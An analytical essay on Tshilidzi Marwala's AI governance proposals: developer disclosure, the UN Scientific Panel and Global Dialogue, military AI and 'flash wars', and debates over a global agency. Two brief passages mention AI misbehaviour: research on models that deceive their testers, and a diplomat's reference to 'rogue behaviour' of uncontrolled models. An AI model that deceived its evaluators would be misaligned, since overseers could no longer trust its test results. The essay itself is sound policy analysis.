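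In Marwala's version, the developer is the cutter. It discloses a model's training data, biases, limits and risks, and proposes ways to test it. The regulator then chooses the strictest or most revealing test, or the most cautious limit on how people may use the model. Marwala thinks developers will therefore be honest from the start. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and designs rules that give people a reason to produce it.

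Sharing a cake this way works mainly because both people, unlike the regulator, can see everything being divided. A developer can leave a dangerous flaw off the list and propose only tests that won't find it, so the regulator picks the strictest of several useless tests. The rule may even discourage honesty, because each risk a developer admits gives the regulator grounds for a harder test. Marwala says that understating a risk makes tighter oversight more likely, but that is true only if somebody discovers the understatement.

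A fine deters a developer from hiding a flaw only if the regulator is likely enough to discover it. Suppose, using invented figures that are not Marwala's, that a developer knows of a flaw, that disclosing it would cost $10 million in repairs and delay, and that the fine for concealing it is $50 million. Disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 20%, since 20% of $50 million is $10 million. At a 10% chance, the developer expects to lose $5 million by hiding the flaw and $10 million by disclosing it, so it hides it.

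The regulator could raise the fine instead. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine above $100 million would be enough, but with a 2% chance it would have to exceed $500 million. Very large fines are hard to impose, and a small company may go bankrupt before it pays one. Independent testing is the better remedy because it raises the chance of detection and may also find flaws that the developer doesn't know about. A fine for concealment doesn't address unknown flaws and could make them more common, since companies could avoid the fine by not looking for flaws. The law should therefore also require developers to look for them.

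Marwala's own comparison with bank stress tests supports the same conclusion. In the main American and European tests, the authorities write the economic scenario that banks must survive, rather than choosing from options the banks propose. His scheme would be much stronger if regulators could add their own tests and give outside researchers access to the model. Developers' suggestions would still be useful, because developers often know best where a model is likely to fail.

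He also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on real users under supervision and gets limited legal protection in return for openness. Sandboxes help regulators find problems such as bias and security flaws, and regulators use what they learn to write later rules. However, a company with something to hide can decline to apply. Countries might also compete to offer the most lenient sandbox, which would officially permit regulatory arbitrage.

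### Settling the trade-offs first

Marwala calls the need to trade off competing aims the "balancing problem". Mackay (2024) reports in *Addressing AI bias a moral imperative, says Prof Marwala* that Marwala applied the idea to global and local governance and looked for the best combination of the two instead of an extreme. Regulatory interoperability is one attempt at that combination. Governance passports also raise a balancing problem, because a full record of how a developer built a model would help regulators but might also help competitors and attackers.

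In July 2026 he developed the idea in the United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*. He argues that law mostly acts after harm has happened, by assigning liability and protecting rights. Governance, by which he means standards, data procedures and oversight, can prevent harm but often needs legal authority. For example, a welfare applicant may have a legal right to challenge an automated decision, but that right is of little use unless the system was built so that others could examine how it reached the decision.

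Marwala advises settling the trade-offs before drafting the law. This is good advice for a ministry, but legislatures often discover what they will trade only when they argue over a text. He admits that recognising a trade-off doesn't resolve it, and he offers no general method for resolving one. This matters for his international plan because two competent governments can look at the same evidence about a facial recognition system and make different choices about privacy and policing. Neither has made a mistake that a shared standard could correct, and each has a reason to refuse the other's certificate.

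Lawmakers also need to know enough to make these choices. In an interview at the UN's AI governance meeting in July 2026, Marwala said that people can't regulate what they don't fully understand (Geneva Solutions, *AI governance depends on tech fluent lawmakers*, 2026). Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because nobody fully understands how the largest models work, including their developers, and lawmakers already regulate medicines without studying pharmacology.

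His fuller explanation, in the United Nations University's *You Can’t Regulate AI Without Fully Understanding It*, is more reasonable. He wants policymakers to ask good questions and notice when a company's claims don't hold up, without having to become engineers. The university plans a fourteenth institute, in Bologna, to bring policymakers closer to the technology. Training would help, but a well-informed legislator still can't examine test results that a company keeps private. A regulator with technical staff and a legal right to see those results would probably do more good.

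### What remains for the UN

By October 2026, Marwala had set out his position as four principles in *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*. The first two are inclusion, so that workers and local communities take part along with governments and companies, and adaptability, so that rules change with the technology. The third is evidence from independent scientists, and the fourth is international coordination through common, interoperable safeguards that leave room for different priorities. He wants "meaningful local agency, not uniformity at all costs".

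These principles are hard to oppose, partly because they don't say what to do when they conflict. Consulting more people takes time, for example, and there isn't much of it when the technology changes every few months. One way to handle this is to consult a wide group on the aims and let a smaller technical group revise the tests, provided that it answers to the wider group.

The October article also gives sovereignty a more positive role. In March, Marwala gave it as the reason a global regulator was unlikely. He now writes of "AI sovereignty", meaning that a society has enough technical, institutional and regulatory capacity to make real choices about AI. He points out that a country can have good internet connections and still depend on foreign computing power, models and data. Such a country has the legal right to reject an unsafe model but may be unable to tell that it is unsafe.

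In this version, the UN would bring governments together, help them agree on which risks are unacceptable, and help develop common measurements and verification methods. ISO and similar bodies would write the technical standards, the G20 would supply political support, and national authorities would enforce the rules. The UN would not license models or fine companies. This role is smaller than a global regulator's, but it is close to the two tasks that he and Gill gave their proposed body in 2023, which were sharing expertise and supporting joint research.

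Guterres made a similar case for alignment in July. According to the United Nations (2026), he said that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility. The G20 and ISO could arrange some of these agreements without the UN, perhaps faster. But most countries have no seat of their own in the G20, and many have little influence over technical standards. If others decide what counts as an adequate test without them, they may end up accepting certificates for medical software that nobody has tried on patients like theirs.

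## 2025–2026: the UN's new AI bodies, military AI and the dispute over a global agency

After adopting the Global Digital Compact, states took eleven months to agree on how its two AI bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, would work. The General Assembly adopted the terms without a vote in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The two bodies provide much of the evidence and discussion that Marwala wanted. But they can't make rules, and they are not allowed to deal with military AI, which he had singled out in 2023 as needing global regulation.

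### What the new bodies can do

Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, the Panel's 40 members review existing research and write one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can warn governments about a risk but can't tell them which law to pass. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. UN employees, including Marwala, are not eligible.

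The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alongside another UN conference, and its co-chairs write a summary. Its listed subjects include the interoperability of different countries' approaches, so Marwala's 2026 proposal clearly fits its agenda. However, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that the Dialogue does not negotiate and that the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget. The resolution invites publicly disclosed donations to both the Dialogue and the panel, including from companies. A panel that assesses AI companies' products shouldn't have to rely on their money, even if the donations are disclosed.

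In 2027, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, the closest thing to a negotiation. The results will go to a review of the Compact, where the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

### Evidence from the Panel

The General Assembly appointed the Panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Marwala later told Consider This, a Malaysian interview programme, that the General Assembly had approved the Panel "almost by consensus". That fairly describes the votes cast, although 72 of the 193 member states did not take part.

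The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. The report warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users, and that the technology was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. The first full report is due in 2027, a very fast schedule by the IPCC's standards.

The speed had drawbacks, and so did the need for agreement. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, told the General Assembly in June that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence. Governments will find such a report hard to dismiss,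 but it is less useful as an early warning, because the first evidence of a new danger is usually contested. The Advisory Body's plan had relied on the Panel to warn states early. The Panel could reduce this problem by publishing minority views. At the February vote, Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

The Panel largely meets Marwala's demand for shared evidence, but the resolution gives it no right to test companies' models or see company records, so it has little to review when companies keep the important results private.

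### A forum in Geneva and a proposal in Bridgetown

About 4,000 people from more than 170 countries came to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Marwala spoke at the event. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. This is the best evidence so far for Marwala's claim that the UN can give a voice to countries that other forums leave out.

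A voice in a two-day meeting is a modest gain, though. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complains that even well-meaning discussions of AI governance are concentrated in Geneva. Urvashi Aneja, an Indian researcher, says that many countries lack the capacity to oversee AI at all. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, takes a position close to Marwala's, saying that effective governance means connecting different approaches rather than making them uniform.

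By the autumn, world leaders were routinely discussing AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised it at the General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017. On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he proposed including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone.

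This list is the closest the UN has come to the common safeguards that Marwala wants. It goes further than the Panel or the Dialogue because independent oversight would require access to the models, but so far it is only a request for talks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wants states to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026. States took 18 months to negotiate the Compact, which is not binding. A short text of principles by late 2027 seems possible, especially if governments use the consultations already planned for that year, but agreement on a system of oversight seems unlikely.

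At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that the ability to cut off a model in an emergency should be a condition of sale. This would give a small country like Barbados some of the real choice that Marwala means by "AI sovereignty". But cutting off a model would be disruptive if hospitals and banks had come to depend on it, and it would not stop an attack by a model running in another country.

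### Marwala on automated war

Marwala was writing about autonomous weapons before he took up his UN post. In *We urgently need international agreements on human rights* (2023), he and Letlhokwa Mpedi, who was about to succeed him as head of the University of Johannesburg, ask who is responsible when such a weapon kills unlawfully. They distinguish between weapons that attack only when a person approves ("human in the loop"), weapons that a person supervises and can stop ("human on the loop"), and weapons that act with nobody involved ("human out of the loop").

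A court martial can try a person who approved the attack, but if nobody approved it, prosecutors may struggle to prove the guilty act and guilty mind that a crime normally requires. The engineer may not have been able to control how the weapon changed after delivery, and the commander may not have known what it would attack. Marwala and Mpedi hoped that states would conclude a binding international agreement before it was too late. Accountability is a real concern, but it doesn't by itself require a ban. States could also make commanders legally answerable for any autonomous weapon they deploy, which would give commanders a strong reason not to use unpredictable ones.

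That July, Marwala wrote in the United Nations University's *Militarization of AI Has Severe Implications for Global Security and Warfare* that each sector would need its own standards for using AI, but that weaponisation "requires global regulation". He feared escalation, an arms race and the misuse of autonomous weapons, though he granted that AI could make targeting more accurate and keep soldiers out of danger. He acknowledged that agreement would be hard because countries' interests differ and much of the technology has both civilian and military uses.

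By April 2026 Marwala's main concern was speed. In the United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, he argues that AI is compressing military decisions that once took hours into seconds or milliseconds, leaving no time for diplomacy. In his example, one side's system estimates a 70% likelihood of enemy aggression and moves to a defensive stance. The enemy's system classifies this as preparation for an attack and responds, which seems to confirm the original prediction. He calls this "algorithmic anticipation" and warns of "flash wars", sudden escalations caused by algorithms reacting to each other.

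A hypothetical example shows how easily alerts can escalate. Each country's system raises its alert when it estimates the chance of attack at above 60%, and each alert adds 15 percentage points to the other side's estimate. Country A starts at 70% and raises its alert. This moves Country B from 50% to 65%, so B raises its own alert and pushes A to 85%, although neither government planned an attack. People have made the same mistake without computers, but in a slower crisis someone can telephone the other capital between steps.

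Marwala proposes three forms of "deliberate friction". Militaries would limit how quickly models can retrain without human oversight, keep auditable records inside their systems, and put a human in or on the loop in critical decisions. Limits on retraining would not have helped in the example above, because both systems follow fixed rules and never learn. Records would mainly help investigators afterwards. Prevention therefore depends on the human, and a human on the loop is not enough. Marwala and Mpedi had pointed out that a supervisor may think all is well while the weapon attacks. If the exchange takes milliseconds, the supervisor can't stop it in time, so by Marwala's reasoning a person should have to approve the action first.

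Prior approval takes time, and people may die because of the delay. Marwala concedes that even a three-second delay can be critical against a hypersonic missile. A country that slows its systems down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, so it has good reason to wait until its rivals agree to do the same. This is a much stronger argument for international rules than his medical example, because national rules can't solve the problem.

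Checking compliance would be difficult, since an army could remove a delay from its software without anyone outside noticing. Nuclear command, which Marwala names as a priority, is probably the best place to start. Leaders there usually have minutes rather than milliseconds to decide, so they lose less by waiting for human approval. In November 2024, at a bilateral meeting that did not involve the UN, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

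In the 2026 Consider This interview, Marwala said that lethal autonomous weapons "must be banned", a stronger position than he and Mpedi had taken. Guterres also supports a ban. A ban or a weaker treaty is of little use unless it defines these weapons, and the hard cases are defensive systems that shoot down missiles faster than a person could react. Marwala does not say whether his ban would cover them.

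### Why the new bodies can't discuss it

The preamble of resolution 79/325 limits "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. A June 2025 draft from the UN General Assembly was looser, describing only the resolution itself as focusing on non-military AI. Under the final wording, the Panel can't assess autonomous weapons, and a session on flash wars would be outside the Dialogue's remit.

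In practice, civilian and military research overlap. Research on whether a model deceives its testers is useful to an army as well as a bank, and the Panel can review that research as long as it sticks to civilian uses. allAfrica's *From Ai to 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Guterres also warned about civilian chips moving to the battlefield when he spoke at the opening of the Dialogue, but a speech by the Secretary-General doesn't widen the mandate.

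The UN deals with military AI separately from civilian AI. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which does not cover civilian AI. The Secretary-General's report under that resolution concentrated on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. States discuss those weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Marwala and Mpedi note that states failed there in 2021 to agree on whether to ban them. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

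This split weakens Marwala's case. The new bodies are not allowed to address the problem that most clearly needs a global rule, so the ban he wants will have to come from somewhere else. In the same interview he presented the Panel as a guide to international norms on AI, but it can't guide norms on this problem. The exclusion may well have been necessary to adopt the resolution without a vote, since military powers would have been much less willing to let a new UN body look at their weapons. If so, it helped his case for civilian rules.

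Countries that want a ban could write a treaty among themselves, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

### Who should lead

The United States objects to the UN's role on grounds of sovereignty. At the February vote, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quotes a US delegate named Lovelace as saying that the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. This worry has some basis, because many governments spy on their citizens, and a majority of states could agree on "safety" standards that help them do it. The United States, whose companies build many of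 the leading models, would have one vote in 193.

The objection applies more to a future regulator than to what the UN has created, since nobody cedes authority to a panel that can only summarise research. The United States also let the resolution through in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote on a different text at the same meeting and was alone in opposing it, so it could easily have done the same with this resolution.

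The American complaint about how the UN chose the Panel has more merit. Guterres picked the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, and the General Assembly then voted on the whole list, so a state could not reject just one person. Ukraine, which supports the Panel, abstained because of a Russian nominee whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

Marwala agrees with the Americans that governments won't hand control of AI to a global regulator, and he thinks national ministries should set the rules for uses such as farming and transport. But he disagrees with them about who should shape the technology. He told Consider This that leaving it to two countries would be a "big, big mistake", and he regretted that some states were withdrawing from UN organisations. He hasn't answered the worry about authoritarian influence. He says the UN's values come from its Charter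 and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but governments that censor their citizens also claim to respect both.

Kerry and colleagues, writing for Brookings before the new bodies existed, argued for distributed governance, in which many institutions would work in parallel, learn as they went and share a vision set out by the UN and its members. This approach suits AI because nobody yet knows which rules work, and a mistake by one institution does less damage than a mistake by a single global one. They also proposed practical steps, such as extending to other countries an American pilot project that gives researchers computing power and data.

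Marwala is now very close to this position. On the United Nations podcast he said that the UN was governing AI internationally, "but it's not only UN", and named the ISO. In the Malaysian interview he added the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. He worries more than Kerry and colleagues about the gaps between institutions, and wants the UN to bring them together so that they don't contradict one another. This is mostly a difference of emphasis, since Kerry and colleagues also want the UN to convene institutions. It would become a real disagreement if the UN tried to direct the others.

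Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall were both involved in the work of the Advisory Body, which declined to recommend an agency in 2024. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) now propose something more ambitious, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states, scientists and companies would begin without a universal treaty, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis", and the United States and China could join later.

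This agency's work would resemble what Marwala and Gill wanted from a UN body in 2023, and it would not be the global regulator that Marwala thinks unlikely. It differs in who would start it. Chesterman and Hall name the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as examples of countries that could build momentum, and none of these is in Africa or Latin America. The agency is meant to become globally representative over time, but its founders would write the first standards, and standards are hard to change once companies have built products around them. A fair compromise would be to reserve seats for poorer countries from the beginning and pay for their experts.

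South Africa wants the General Assembly to commit to a global framework. Molobela (2026), in *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, reports that its UN ambassador, Mxolisi Nkosi, asked for a statement to that effect in September. Nkosi pointed out that even technology companies had called for slower development because of uncontrolled models and "rogue behaviour". He has a strong argument that countries that build none of these systems still face the danger, and no smaller group of countries has to listen to them. Marwala shares this concern, though as a UN official he does not speak for South Africa. Nkosi did not explain what the framework would contain, but Marwala has at least proposed recognised tests, records and standards.

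### Slow to agree, and unable to compel

The hardest objection to Marwala's case is that universal bodies are slow and can't bind the leading AI powers. He partly answers the point about speed by proposing to leave fast-changing technical matters to industry experts and standards bodies, while the UN does the slower work of agreeing on principles. The Panel's first report gives this some support, because it shows that a UN body can assess evidence in months when it doesn't have to negotiate a policy. In his article on automated war, he also argues that diplomacy and law are slow for good reasons, since people need time to weigh consequences and build legitimacy. That is true of a decision to go to war, but it does little to help a country waiting two years for a standard on models that change every few months.

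Marwala has much less to offer on power. Camelli and de Mooij, citing the International Telecommunication Union, report that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Marwala appeals to proper values, incentives and regulation, but doesn't explain what would make the American or Chinese government accept a rule it disliked.

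For civilian AI, market access is the most promising source of pressure. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French president Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a country. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. If the EU, India and Japan all required the same independent tests, American developers would have a strong reason to take them, whatever their own government thought of the UN. Marwala's governance passports could work the same way. But this depends on large markets acting together, which a General Assembly vote can't compel.

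Market pressure is much less useful for governing military AI. An army doesn't need permission to sell to the countries it might fight, so the leading powers have to agree for their own reasons. Marwala's fear of flash wars suggests the best reason, which is that neither side gains from a war nobody meant to start.
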